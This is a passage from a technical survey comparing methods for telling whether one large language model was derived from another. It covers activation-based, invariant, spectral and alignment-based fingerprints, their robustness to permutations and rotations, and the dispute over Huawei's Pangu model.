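This task is much easier than deciding whether two models are related at all. The correct family was always among the six candidates, and it only had to score higher than the other five. An unrelated base could score 0.8 without causing an error if the true base scored 0.9. In a dispute between two developers, there may be only one claimed source, so the examiner has to decide whether its score is high enough to support the claim.

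Tang and colleagues tested that harder decision on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, with a threshold of 0.5. REEF classified every pair as related. A higher threshold would have done better, since the related pairs averaged 0.889 and the unrelated pairs 0.728. *Beyond QA Matching* reran REEF on 34 models and found that related pairs outscored unrelated ones about 95–97% of the time, far more often than in Zeng and colleagues' tests. But REEF ranked the correct model first in only 15 of 22 cases, so choosing the nearest candidate is not always reliable either, especially when there are many candidates.

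### Comparing refusal directions

Xu and Sheng's own fingerprint comes from the way models respond to harmful requests. At each layer, they average the activations for about 5,000 harmful prompts, subtract the average for 5,000 harmless ones, and scale the difference to length 1. They average the resulting directions over the middle layers to get one refusal vector per model, then compare models by the cosine similarity of these vectors.

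The method identified the family of all 76 derived models in the main test. Quantized models had similarities of 0.97 or more with their bases, and fine-tuned models ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. Two models whose developers had removed their refusal behaviour still scored about 0.5. Among eight independent models, the average similarity was below 0.01 in absolute value, so Xu and Sheng suggest rejecting any match below 0.2.

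Independent models score low because cosine similarity compares vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the models' coordinates are unrelated. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.016. The low scores therefore do not show that the models refuse in different ways. Relying on coordinates lets the method avoid REEF's false matches but makes it vulnerable to symmetries. If someone permutes or rotates the residual stream, the refusal vector changes with it, and a functionally equivalent copy can look unrelated. Xu and Sheng did not test permuted or rotated copies. A pruned model also scored only about 0.3 with other models derived from the same base.

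### Measuring movement between layers

Tang and colleagues' alternative, TrFP, uses the changes in a model's activations from one layer to the next. Two models might arrive at similar representations by different routes, while a fine-tuned model would mostly keep the route of its base. Let h₀ be the last token's vector before the first layer and hₗ its vector after layer l. For each prompt and layer, TrFP records three numbers:

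- the size of the layer's update relative to its input, ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖
- the change in that relative size since the previous layer
- the total distance from the start, ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. At each layer, TrFP subtracts the average over all prompts so that the fingerprint reflects how prompts differ. It also divides each of the three measures by its overall spread. For every prompt and layer, it then takes the cosine similarity between the two models' three numbers, and it averages the results. If one model has more layers, the method compares layers at the same relative depth. For a model with 32 layers and 200 prompts, the fingerprint is only 19,200 numbers.

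Tang and colleagues prove that permutations leave the three numbers unchanged. Their proof for the residual stream uses only the fact that permutations preserve lengths, so it also applies to rotations. Scaling the whole stream changes the third number, but dividing by the overall spread cancels the change. In tests on permuted copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, TrFP's average scores were all at least 0.9968. They fell slightly short of 1 because of rounding in 16-bit arithmetic.

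The table gives results for models from seven families, with a threshold of 0.5 for every method. AttnDiff applies CKA to differences in attention between pairs of conflicting prompts. The direct weight comparison covers slightly fewer pairs because it could not handle quantized models.

| Method | Related pairs accepted | Unrelated pairs rejected | Average score, related | Average score, unrelated |
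|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weight comparison | 91.7% | 100% | 0.906 | 0.034 |
| REEF | 100% | 0% | 0.889 | 0.728 |
| AttnDiff | 100% | 28.6% | 0.988 | 0.751 |
| TrFP | 100% | 100% | 0.887 | 0.248 |

A shared threshold favours methods whose scores happen to fall on either side of it. A more serious concern is that a fingerprint can look very reliable on one collection of models and produce many false matches on another. *AttnDiff* (2026) reported an average score of only 0.1647 for eight unrelated models in its own test, compared with 0.751 here. Other researchers have not yet given TrFP the same scrutiny.

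The seven families also leave out the hardest case, two models with the same architecture and training data but different random starts. If training makes representations converge, it might also make the route between them converge. TrFP's average of 0.248 for unrelated pairs is well below the threshold but clearly above zero.

TrFP also depends on secret prompts. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models to lower the score, it fell towards −1 on the prompts used in the fine-tuning but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private set. An outside auditor could not check a result without seeing the private prompts, and publishing them would weaken later tests. Tang and colleagues say the method still needs testing on more architectures and against stronger attacks.

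### Groups of units that activate together

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) borrows independent component analysis from brain imaging, where neuroscientists use it to find regions whose activity rises and falls together. FNF applies it to the outputs of a transformer block on ten passages of text and finds 64 groups of co-active coordinates in each model. It then averages the activity within each group at every token, which gives 64 curves per passage.

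FNF then compares every curve from one model with every curve from the other by Spearman correlation, which measures whether two curves rise and fall in the same order, regardless of scale. It averages each pair's correlation over the passages and reports the highest of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 averages. Liu and colleagues treat correlations above 0.5 as strong, provided the curves match on most passages.

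Reordering the coordinates changes the labels of the group members but not their activity. In tests on three permuted models, FNF's scores were all above 0.997. A rotation, however, mixes the individual coordinates, and FNF picks out the ones that contribute most to each group, so the same groups are not guaranteed to reappear. Liu and colleagues tested only permutations and rescalings.

FNF gave lower scores than CKA to several unrelated pairs. ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3-8B scored 0.91 under CKA but 0.32 under FNF. FNF also did better on Solar 10.7B, which its developers built by expanding Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48 and training it further. Solar and Mistral scored 0.57 under FNF and 0.32 under CKA. However, FNF reports the highest of 4,096 correlations, which raises the score even for unrelated models. Gröger and colleagues warn against reporting only the best pair of layers for the same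 reason.

FNF's scores also reflect a broader kind of relatedness than shared starting weights. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.54 with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.46 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Liu and colleagues present this resemblance as evidence that FNF can recognise a model family. But developers normally train models of different sizes from separate random weights, which makes them independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition. Tang and colleagues accordingly count Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as unrelated, so by their standard the score of 0.54 would be a false match.

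## Fingerprints built from quantities that symmetries do not change

Activation comparisons depend on the prompts an examiner chooses. An examiner who can read the weights can instead calculate a quantity from them that symmetries do not change. This requires no prompts and no search for the right permutation or rotation.

### Invariants and how they fail

An invariant always belongs to a stated class of symmetries. If G is the class, a quantity I is an invariant for G when

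I(g·θ) = I(θ)

for every g in G and every setting of the weights θ. The small ReLU network from earlier sections has incoming weights (1, 2) and (3, −1), with lengths of 2.24 and 3.16. A sorted list of these lengths survives any reordering of the units. It does not survive rescaling, because multiplying the second unit's incoming weights by 10 turns 3.16 into 31.6. If we multiply each length by the unit's outgoing weight (2 or 5), we get 4.47 and 15.8, which neither reordering nor rescaling can change.

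An invariant can fail in two ways. A symmetry outside its class can change it, as rescaling changes the plain lengths, making a copy look unrelated. Unrelated models can also share the same value. A network with incoming weights (2, 1) and (1, 3) and the same outgoing weights also gives 4.47 and 15.8, but for the input (1, 1) it outputs 26 instead of 16. Protecting against one failure often makes the other more likely. No symmetry in this report changes the number of layers, for example, but thousands of unrelated models have the same number.

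A provenance test also needs a quantity that changes little during fine-tuning or pruning. Symmetry can't guarantee this, so researchers have to measure it.

The query-key product W_QᵀW_K in attention is a natural invariant. For example, if A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K leaves the product unchanged.

| Matrix | Original rows | Rows after the change |
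|---|---|---|
| W_Q | (1, 2) and (0, 1) | (2, 5) and (1, 3) |
| W_K | (2, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, −1) and (0, 2) |
| W_QᵀW_K | (2, 0) and (5, 1) | (2, 0) and (5, 1) |

All eight weights are different, but the product is the same.

### HuRef

*HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) began by treating all of a model's weights as one long vector. Ten models derived from Meta's original LLaMA-7B had a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 with it, while four independent models with the same architecture scored below 0.016. The vector's direction also changed less as training went on. In a model with 350 million weights, checkpoints 50,000 steps apart had a similarity of 0.56 early in training and 0.94 near the end.

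The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA with an extra penalty on resemblance to the original. When the similarity had fallen to 0.97, the model's average benchmark score had dropped from 62.5 to 40.3. This suggests that the resemblance is hard to train away without damaging the model. But applying a symmetry can remove the resemblance without damaging it, so HuRef compares products of matrices instead of the raw weights.

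Let E be a table with one token's embedding in each row. HuRef's first product is

E W_QᵀW_K Eᵀ.

Suppose someone reorders the residual stream with a permutation matrix P and changes the basis inside the heads with A. Then E becomes EPᵀ, W_Q becomes AW_QPᵀ, W_K becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_KPᵀ, and everything added cancels:

EPᵀ · PW_QᵀAᵀ · (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_KPᵀ · PEᵀ = E W_QᵀW_K Eᵀ.

The result is a table with one row and one column per token. Each entry is roughly the attention score from one token's embedding to another's if both entered the layer directly. HuRef builds similar tables from the value and output matrices and from the two stages of the feed-forward block. It takes the tables from the last two layers and uses the 4,096 rarest tokens that occur in a large reference text, because further training changes their embeddings least. The similarity between two models is the cosine similarity of their tables.

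Thirteen models derived from LLaMA-7B scored between 0.83 and 1.00 against it. In a demanding test, four small models that shared their architecture, data and training settings and differed only in their random seeds scored at most 0.024 with one another. Among 24 larger independent models, only three of the 276 pairs scored above 0.1, and the highest score, 0.46, was for two sizes of Meta's OPT. The tables list relations between tokens, so models with the same vocabulary and similar training text might resemble each other.

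Some derived models score lower than the OPT pair. In the *SELF* comparison, CodeLlama and Llemma, both made by training Llama 2 on at least 500 billion more tokens, had HuRef scores of only 0.26 and 0.23 with Llama 2. No single threshold could accept these two and reject the OPT pair. In the later *AWM* tests, with a threshold that accepted at most 1% of unrelated pairs, HuRef recognised 87% of related pairs overall, but only half of those with extensive further training.

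Another risk is that an accuser could choose tokens that raise the HuRef score between unrelated models, which *SELF* tests in an experiment. Fixing a rule for choosing tokens in advance limits this risk only if everyone follows the rule.

HuRef can also turn its tables into a picture of a dog, so that a company can publish a fingerprint without revealing its model's weights. Related models produce similar pictures. Because the company could publish a picture that doesn't come from its model, the published version of *HuRef* adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs.

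### The counterexample to HuRef

The 2023 paper stated that HuRef's products covered every change that preserves both a model's architecture and its output. Zhu and colleagues disproved this by rotating the residual stream and replacing the normalization gains, a combination that leaves the output unchanged. If Q is the rotation, G the old gains and G′ the new ones, HuRef's first product becomes

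E QᵀG′⁻¹QG W_QᵀW_K GQᵀG′⁻¹Q Eᵀ.

The rotation no longer cancels, because G′⁻¹ stands between Qᵀ and Q. The table gives HuRef's scores against Llama 2-7B for its three products.

| Model | Query-key | Value-output | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, fine-tuned from Llama 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 itself, rotated and with new gains | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Vicuna, rotated and with new gains | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
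| LLaMA-7B (independent) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AmberChat (independent) | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA (independent) | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On the query-key product, Llama 2 resembled its own transformed copy less than it resembled any of the three independent models. On the other two products, the copies scored slightly higher than the independent models, but three models are too few to set a threshold.

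HuRef had assumed that the coordinates of the residual stream can only be reordered, and that the gains stay attached to them. Its equations left out normalization to keep the notation short, so nothing in the products could compensate for a change in the gains. Folding the gains into the matrices first would fix this particular problem. With Ŵ = WG, the rotated product is

EQᵀ · QŴ_QᵀŴ_KQᵀ · QEᵀ = E Ŵ_QᵀŴ_K Eᵀ,

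whatever gains the copy uses. This makes the product invariant for a larger class of symmetries, but still not necessarily for all of them.

### Keeping the sizes and discarding the directions

Spectral fingerprints leave out the embeddings and keep less of each matrix. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is zero except for the singular values on its diagonal. The singular values measure how much M stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and U and V contain those directions. A rotation on either side of M changes U or V but not the singular values.

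The query-key product in the example, with rows (2, 0) and (5, 1), has singular values of 5.47 and 0.37. A diagonal matrix with entries 5.47 and 0.37 has the same singular values, but a head with that product would give tokens quite different scores. Eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales vectors that stay on the same line, can distinguish the two. The first matrix has eigenvalues of 2 and 1, while the diagonal one has 5.47 and 0.37. Eigenvalues stay the same under any change of basis that turns M into CMC⁻¹, but they still leave out most of the information about direction.

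*SELF* takes the 256 largest singular values of W_QᵀW_K and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_QW_Kᵀ from each of the first eight layers. The two products have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so both lists describe the same matrix in each layer. *SELF* scales each list to unit length and adds up the absolute differences between two models' lists. A small total indicates a common origin.

Singular values change only gradually during training. If training adds ΔM to a matrix, no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of ΔM. Eigenvalues can be much less stable. For example, both eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1) are 1. Changing the 0 to 0.01 moves them to 0 and 2, but moves neither singular value by more than 0.01.

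*SELF* still recognized related models after long further training. Llemma was at a distance of 12.7 from Llama 2, and Qwen2.5-Coder was 21.0 from Qwen2.5-7B, while no unrelated model was closer than 34 to either base. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was only 3.4 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which supplied its starting weights. Pruning left a smaller margin. A version of Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion weights was at 23.3, just under the threshold of 24, though further training reduced the distance to 16.8. The researchers chose the threshold after measuring the gap between related and unrelated models, so results on new models could be worse.

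*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, which compares models using the singular values of the query-key and value-output products. It concentrates on the largest ones, because earlier research found that fine-tuning mainly affects directions with small singular values. GhostSpec rescales each list of singular values to run from 0 to 1 and measures the mean squared difference between every layer of one model and every layer of the other. If the models have different depths, it matches their layers in order, choosing the matching that minimizes the total difference plus a penalty for each skipped layer.

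Llemma scored 0.95 for similarity to Llama 2, where higher means more similar. A copy with 70% of its weights removed and then trained further scored 0.97, and the model cut to 1.3 billion weights scored 0.89. Across 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec's F1 score was 0.987. F1 is 1 only if a test accepts every related pair and no unrelated ones. However, the researchers set each method's threshold to give the best F1 on those same pairs, so the result is optimistic.

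GhostSpec produced more false matches in another group's tests. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 2-7B with six unrelated models, and four of them had GhostSpec scores of 0.80 or more. The highest was 0.94, for the original LLaMA-7B. A Chinese version of Llama 2, which is derived from it, scored only 0.80. The singular values of independent models can therefore be more alike than those of a base model and its descendant.

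Like HuRef, the products in *SELF* and GhostSpec are vulnerable to changes in the gains. Replacing the gains multiplies the query-key product on both sides by a diagonal matrix D. In the small example, if D has entries 2 and 1, the product's rows become (8, 0) and (10, 1), and its eigenvalues change from 2 and 1 to 8 and 1. Folding in the gains first solves this problem too, because the folded product then changes only by a rotation, which preserves its singular values and eigenvalues.

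### One number per matrix

Zhang, Liu and colleagues reduce each matrix to a single number that describes how the largest values in its spectrum are spread out. They start from the n eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W, and sort them from λ₁, the smallest, to λₙ. With k = n/2, they calculate

α = 1 + k / [ln(λₙ/λₙ₋ₖ) + ln(λₙ₋₁/λₙ₋ₖ) + … + ln(λₙ₋ₖ₊₁/λₙ₋ₖ)].

For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, k is 2 and the comparison value λₙ₋ₖ is 2. The logarithms of 8/2 and 4/2 add up to 2.08, so α = 1 + 2/2.08 = 1.96. Multiplying the matrix by a constant or rotating it on either side leaves these ratios unchanged.

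A model with 32 layers and seven matrices per layer has 224 such numbers. For each type of matrix, the method ranks the layers by α in both models and measures how well the two rankings agree. The similarity score is the average agreement over the seven types.

The method correctly matched 126 of 128 derived models to their bases by choosing the highest-scoring of eight bases, but the scores of related and unrelated models overlap. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored at least 0.97 with it, and the six unrelated models scored between 0.60 and 0.92. But copies with 30% or 50% of their weights removed scored 0.89, lower than the independent LLaMA-7B, and a copy with 70% removed scored 0.40, lower than every unrelated model.

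The scores may be high partly because α reflects how thoroughly a developer has trained each layer, as well as where the model came from. Zhang and colleagues used the same signatures to predict benchmark scores for 499 models, averaging the scores of the three models with the most similar signatures. The average error on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about two points. Some of this accuracy could come from closely related models in the collection.

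The method also lacks some of the invariance that products have. An invertible change inside an attention head that stretches some directions more than others usually alters α for both W_Q and W_K.

### Standard deviations by layer

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) use an even simpler summary, the standard deviation of all the numbers in a matrix. They calculate it for the query, key, value and output matrices in every layer, which gives four curves showing how the spread of the weights varies with depth. They shift and scale each curve to mean 0 and variance 1, then correlate it with the corresponding curve from another model. They stretch the shorter curve by interpolation if the models have different numbers of layers.

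The standard deviation is closely related to the singular values. The weights in a large matrix usually average close to zero, so their variance is nearly

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / (number of weights),

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values. Reordering rows or columns leaves the standard deviation exactly the same, and rotating the matrix leaves it almost the same. Scaling every layer equally has no effect after the curves are normalised.

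Yoon and colleagues also describe the method as robust to linear projection, but it is not robust to invertible changes of basis in general. In the 2×2 example, the change of basis raises the standard deviation of W_Q from 0.71 to 1.48. If such changes differ from layer to layer, they alter the shape of the curve.

The table compares how much each fingerprint keeps for a model the size of Llama 2-7B.

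| Fingerprint | Numbers kept | What they describe | Does every invertible change inside a head cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | about 101 million | Relations between tokens in two layers | yes |
| GhostSpec | up to 262,144 | Singular values of two products per layer | yes |
| *SELF* | 4,096 | Largest singular values and eigenvalues in eight layers | yes |
| Spectral Signatures | 224 | Shape of each matrix's spectrum | no |
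| Standard deviations | 128 | Spread of each attention matrix | no |

A short fingerprint can still distinguish models. *SELF* separated the models in its own tests with far fewer numbers than HuRef uses. But when a method keeps only one number per matrix, many unrelated models can produce similar curves, especially if the curves follow a smooth trend. For example, if the spread grows with depth as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one model and as 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 in another, the correlation is 0.98.

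### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Based on their method, Yoon and colleagues claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derives from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Only Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, so they proposed that Huawei had upcycled Qwen's feed-forward blocks into several experts. Huawei denied the claim. In its technical report, Huawei describes training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens.

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, with an average of 0.927. Most other pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' feed-forward matrices also had similar curves. As a check, Yoon and colleagues examined a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from Qwen-1.8B, and its attention curves still resembled those of its source.

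These results make a shared origin more plausible, but they do not show how often independent models would match this closely. Yoon and colleagues call such a coincidence extremely unlikely but do not calculate its probability. They compared only twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, although not all of them necessarily share weights.

*AWM* later measured the method's error rates on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. With a threshold that misclassified at most 1% of the unrelated pairs as related, the method detected 75% of the related ones.

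| How developers made the derived model | Related pairs detected |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10 of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 |
| Adding images, video or audio | 10 of 10 |
| Upcycling | 8 of 10 |
| Extensive further training | 3 of 10 |
| Pruning | 4 of 10 |

The missed cases show that a low correlation is weak evidence of independence. The relevant risk for Huawei is a false match, meaning a high correlation between unrelated models, and the missed cases are not evidence of that. The test included only 90 unrelated pairs, drawn from 20 models, so it can't measure a very low false-match rate precisely.

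Two of the spectral methods also found Pangu close to Qwen2.5-14B. GhostSpec gave Pangu a similarity score of 0.93 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 with a mathematics model fine-tuned from it. Wang and colleagues call this a potential connection and write that "further evidence is needed". In the same comparison, Llama 2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies, scored 0.78. Spectral Signatures gave Pangu 0.91 with Qwen2.5-14B but only 0.30 with Qwen1.5-14B. Zhang and colleagues present this result as a success for their method, but they assume that Pangu was derived from Qwen, which is disputed. The 0.91 is also lower than the 0.92 they found for LLaMA-7B and Llama 2-7B, which are independent.

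The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate tests would be, because all three summarise the sizes of numbers in the same attention matrices. Anything that gave two independent models similar sizes at each depth could produce a false match in all three. Evidence that individual weights or directions in Pangu correspond to those in Qwen would be much harder to explain by coincidence.

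## Fingerprints that align two models before comparing them

Invariants avoid the problem of symmetries by discarding everything a symmetry can change. An examiner can instead estimate which symmetry relates two models, undo it, and compare the weights position by position. This keeps far more information, so a match is harder to explain by coincidence than a resemblance between two lists of singular values. However, the examiner may pick the alignment that makes the models look most alike, and with enough alignments to choose from, even unrelated models look alike.

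### How AWM aligns two models

AWM (Zeng et al., ICLR 2026) aligns the residual-stream coordinates of two models, then compares their query and key matrices. It starts with the embedding tables because the row for "cat" belongs to the same token in both models, even if they order their coordinates differently. If the vocabularies differ, AWM uses only the tokens they share, and about 100 are enough.

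Each column of an embedding table holds one coordinate's values across the shared tokens. Suppose models A and B each have two coordinates and share three tokens.

| Token | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| run | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

AWM calculates the cosine similarity of every column of A with every column of B. A1 scores −0.28 with B1 and 1 with B2, while A2 scores −1 with B1 and 0.28 with B2. AWM then takes the absolute values and solves the linear assignment problem, which pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. The second pair's negative similarity shows that this coordinate's sign was also flipped. B's numbers are twice as large as A's, but this doesn't affect cosine similarity.

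AWM next applies the same reordering and sign flips to A's query and key matrices. If A's W_Q has rows (1, 4) and (2, 1), they become (−4, 1) and (−1, 2). If B is a copy of A, B's W_Q should match this transformed W_Q, except for an overall scale and any rotation of the query coordinates that RoPE permits.

The method uses CKA, which is unaffected by that remaining rotation, so there is no need to estimate it. The rows that CKA compares here are residual-stream coordinates instead of inputs, so its table of dot products is W_QᵀW_Q, which stays the same when the query coordinates are rotated.

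The final score is the average absolute CKA value for the query and key matrices over all layers, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM scores every pair of layers and uses linear assignment again to match them. The whole comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a single NVIDIA 3090 graphics card.

### Results on 150 pairs

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. Sixteen models derived from Llama 2 scored between 96.6 and 99.99 when compared with their base models. The unrelated pairs averaged 0.49 for models with about 7 billion weights and 0.26 for those with about 13 billion. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5, for the two versions of OpenLLaMA, a pair that scored 95.3 under REEF.

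A standard summary of such results is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. The AUC was 1.000 for AWM, 0.957 for HuRef and 0.778 for REEF. The researchers also calculated a Z-score for each related pair, which is how many standard deviations its score lies from the average for unrelated pairs. Each row of the table covers ten related pairs.

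| How developers made the derived model | Lowest AWM Z-score | AWM AUC | HuRef AUC | REEF AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 343 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 355 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| Adding images, video or audio | 290 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.648 |
| Upcycling | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.508 |
| Extensive further training | 135 | 1.000 | 0.879 | 0.857 |
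| Pruning | 12 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.692 |

The score of 135 is for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and its base model, which Alibaba trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens to make the Coder model. HuRef gave the pair a Z-score of only 0.57, so it could not distinguish them from unrelated models.

AWM's advantage depends heavily on the debiased version of CKA. Ordinary CKA has a bias, which Tang and colleagues measured. The formula for that bias implies that two unrelated random 4,096-by-4,096 matrices would score about 0.5. When Zeng and colleagues switched to ordinary CKA, the average Z-score for fine-tuned models fell from 356 to 18.

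The weakest result was for Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by pruning a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Its Z-score was 12, while every other related pair had a Z-score above 100. The published scores and Z-scores imply a standard deviation of about 0.28 points, so this pair scored only about 3.8 out of 100. That is above the highest unrelated score of 1.5, but an examiner who had set the threshold at 5 in advance would have missed the relationship.

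The scores of unrelated pairs probably don't follow a normal distribution, because the OpenLLaMA pair is about 4 standard deviations above the average, which would happen about once in 30,000 pairs if they did. A Z-score of 12 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be under a normal distribution, where it would be practically impossible by chance. All the unrelated pairs also consisted of models of similar size, so the test doesn't show how high an unrelated pair might score when one model is much narrower than the other, as in the Llama 3.2 1B comparison.

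### Rotations of the residual stream

AWM looks only for reorderings, sign flips and a common scale because, in general, no other change to the embeddings passes through RMSNorm with its gains left in place. Zeng and colleagues prove that a change passes through a block if it passes through every step of the block. But a rotation of the whole model can pass through the block without passing through every step, because the matrices after the norm can absorb it. AWM's list of possible changes is therefore incomplete for Llama-style models.

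The list is closer to complete for models that also normalize each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that a general rotation of the stream changes the function of such a model, because no matrix follows the gains in that normalization to absorb them.

A general rotation turns each column of the embedding table into a mixture of all the old columns. If the old columns are uncorrelated and equally long, their cosine similarities with the new ones are the entries of the rotation matrix. For a random rotation of 4,096 coordinates, these entries are typically about 0.016 in size, and the best match for a column is only about 0.06. AWM's pairing would then be close to arbitrary, and its score would probably fall to the level of unrelated models.

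Zeng and colleagues do not report testing this case. They applied scaling, reordering, sign flips and "orthogonal transformations" to five models, and AWM gave every altered copy a score of 100%. However, they define the orthogonal transformations as rotations of the query and key coordinates, which by design do not affect CKA.

AWM also compares the query and key matrices as the file stores them, so replacing the normalization gains can change its score unless the examiner first folds the gains into those matrices. A third limitation is that CKA cancels only a scale factor shared by all query coordinates, while RoPE allows a different one for each pair.

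Developers may rotate the stream for ordinary technical reasons. *ConQuR* (2026), a quantization method, folds in the gains and rotates the stream so that the model loses less accuracy when stored in fewer bits. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same symmetry as the basis of SliceGPT, a pruning method. A low AWM score for a model processed this way would not show that the model is independent.

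### Why fitting a rotation can mislead

Zhu and colleagues concluded that searching for the best rotation, instead of the best reordering, is an unreliable way to undo a rotation. They fitted the rotation that brought a weight matrix from one model as close as possible to the corresponding matrix from another, and found that it also aligned independent models. The same happened with activations.

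A calculation with random numbers shows how large the effect can be. If X and Y are two matrices of the same size, the best rotation A gives AX and Y a cosine similarity of

(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖),

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of YXᵀ. For large square matrices of independent random numbers, this is about 0.75. The table compares it with other kinds of alignment for two unrelated matrices with 4,096 rows and columns.

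| Alignment allowed | Best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| None | about 0 |
| Reordering and sign flips | about 0.06 |
| Any rotation | about 0.75 |
| Any invertible matrix | 1 |

Reordering has little effect because it allows relatively little freedom. Specifying the order and signs of 4,096 coordinates takes about 47,000 bits, whereas a rotation has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, half as many as there are entries in the matrix it is fitted to.

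Zeng and colleagues give a similar reason for not estimating the rotation of the query coordinates. Estimating it would add d² parameters for d coordinates, which they consider too many when d is close to the width of the model. CKA avoids the problem because the rotation doesn't change its score, so nothing has to be fitted. This discards some information, but unrelated matrices still score close to zero under the debiased version.

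Another safeguard is to fit the alignment on one part of the model and test it on another. AWM finds the reordering from the embeddings and calculates the score from the query and key matrices. If the alignment were a rotation, this test would expose a chance fit, but might not expose one that reflected real similarities between independent models. Both models may place "cat" near "dog" and far from "Tuesday", so a rotation that lines up some of their tokens could line up the others too. Reordering is much less likely to reveal such similarities, because independent models usually represent them in unrelated directions.

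### Testing whether the rotation is close to a reordering

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) introduces MDIR, a method that fits a rotation between two models and tests whether it is unusually close to a permutation. A good fit is not treated as evidence. The rotation should be close to the identity matrix for a fine-tuned model, close to the matching permutation for a reordered copy, and random-looking for independent models.

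MDIR first fits the rotation to the embeddings of the shared tokens. It then finds the permutation that selects one entry from each row and column of the rotation matrix with the largest possible sum, c. With n coordinates, an exact permutation gives c = n. For a random rotation and a permutation chosen in advance, c is typically only about 1 in size. Because MDIR chooses the best of n! permutations, it multiplies the probability of such a sum by n!:

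p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2).

This is an approximate upper limit on how often independent models would match this well. For the 896 coordinates of Qwen2.5-0.5B, n! is about e⁵¹⁹⁹, so c counts as evidence only if it exceeds √(2 × 5,199), or about 102.

To test this, Zhang and Goldstein replaced the model's tokenizer, set all the embeddings to zero and trained the whole model further. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, which was not significant. After 4.8 billion tokens, it was 254.6, and MDIR matched all 896 coordinates correctly. The model had learned its new embeddings in the old coordinates, presumably because its other weights still used them.

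One control used four small models trained from two random seeds on two datasets. MDIR linked only models with the same seed, so learning from the same data did not produce a false match. On LeaFBench, a collection of related and unrelated models, MDIR classified every pair correctly, while HuRef had an AUC of 0.994 and REEF 0.896. Any p-value threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵'¹⁰⁵ would have given MDIR the same result.

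MDIR also gave much clearer evidence about Llama 3.2 1B than AWM did. It linked the model to Llama 3.1 8B with p = 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ and identified which 16 of the larger model's 32 layers Meta had kept. Zhu and colleagues matched 13 of those 16 layers by a different method, and all 13 matches agree with MDIR's.

Such a tiny p-value is not the probability of a false accusation, because the formula assumes that independent models produce a uniformly random rotation. Zhang and Goldstein prove this for embeddings drawn from a normal distribution, but it may not hold after training with Adam, which does not treat all directions alike. They acknowledge that Adam is harder to analyse and rely on experiments to show that the method still works.

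A general rotation of the stream is also difficult for MDIR, because the fitted rotation is then no closer to a permutation than it would be for independent models. For this case, Zhang and Goldstein propose keeping the rotation fitted to the embeddings and using it to look for matching coordinates in the other matrices. They test robustness to added noise and a new tokenizer, but not to a rotated stream, and warn that some combinations of changes might escape detection. Zhu and colleagues instead compute two separate alignments of the same hidden units and test whether the alignments agree, so a good fit alone does not count as evidence.

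## Testing whether two models share an origin

Most fingerprints need a collection of unrelated models to show which scores are unusually high. Zhu and colleagues make this comparison using only the two models being tested. Ordinary training favours no particular unit order, so it is just as likely to produce a copy of a model with its units shuffled as the original. If the original resembles the second model far more than its shuffled copies do, the two models probably share starting weights.

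### The null hypothesis and the shuffled copies

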